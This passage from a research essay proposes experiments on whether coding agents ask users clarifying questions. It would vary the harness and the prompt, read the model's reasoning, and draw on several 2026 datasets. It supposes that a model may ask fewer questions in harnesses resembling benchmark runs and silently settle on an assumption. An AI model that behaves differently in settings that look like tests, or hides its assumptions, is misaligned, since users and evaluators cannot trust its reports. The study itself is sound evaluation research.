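A cheaper experiment would require no training. Researchers would run one model in several harnesses, such as mini-SWE-agent, OpenHands, Codex and Claude Code, with the same system prompt, question tool and simulated user in each. They would then repeat the runs with a second prompt that encourages questions.

Researchers couldn't use each product as it comes, because the harness also affects how well a model performs. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that OpenAI's models consistently score higher in the Codex CLI than in a harness with only a command line, with differences ranging from 4% for GPT-5.4 to 25% for GPT-5. A model that performs better in a familiar harness may also ask fewer questions there because it gets stuck less often. The researchers would therefore need to compare questions about the same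 missing information, whether or not the model went on to write working code.

If the number of questions depended on the prompt in every harness, instructions would be the main influence at the time of use. If the model asked fewer questions in harnesses that resemble benchmark runs, even with the same prompt and a user who answers, it would probably have learned to associate those harnesses with not asking. If it rarely asked questions in any harness, the experiment couldn't show whether it had a general habit of not asking or failed to notice that information was missing.

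Researchers could investigate that last case by reading what the model wrote before it chose. A model that wrote "This could return None or raise an error; I'll return None" had noticed both readings. If it never mentioned the error, they could ask it after the run to list its assumptions, although a model may think of an alternative only when somebody asks. They could also tell it that one detail is missing, without naming it. A model that then asks about the error could find the gap but needed a reason to look.

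Several newer datasets could supply realistic material. *SWE-Together* (2026) turns recorded coding sessions into repeatable tasks, with a simulated user who steps in under conditions taken from the original session. It measures separately whether the final code is correct and how often the user had to correct the agent. *SWE-DIVE* (2026) gives its simulated users different roles, which would show whether a result depends on who is answering. *SWE-chat* (2026) contains coding sessions with real users, so outsiders could count the questions without relying on a company's own figures.

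A company that runs a coding agent could test this in a way outsiders can't, by randomly assigning consenting customers to versions of the same agent trained with or without a user to answer questions. All versions would have the same system prompt. The company could record how many questions each version asked, how many minutes customers spent answering, and how often they later undid the agent's work.
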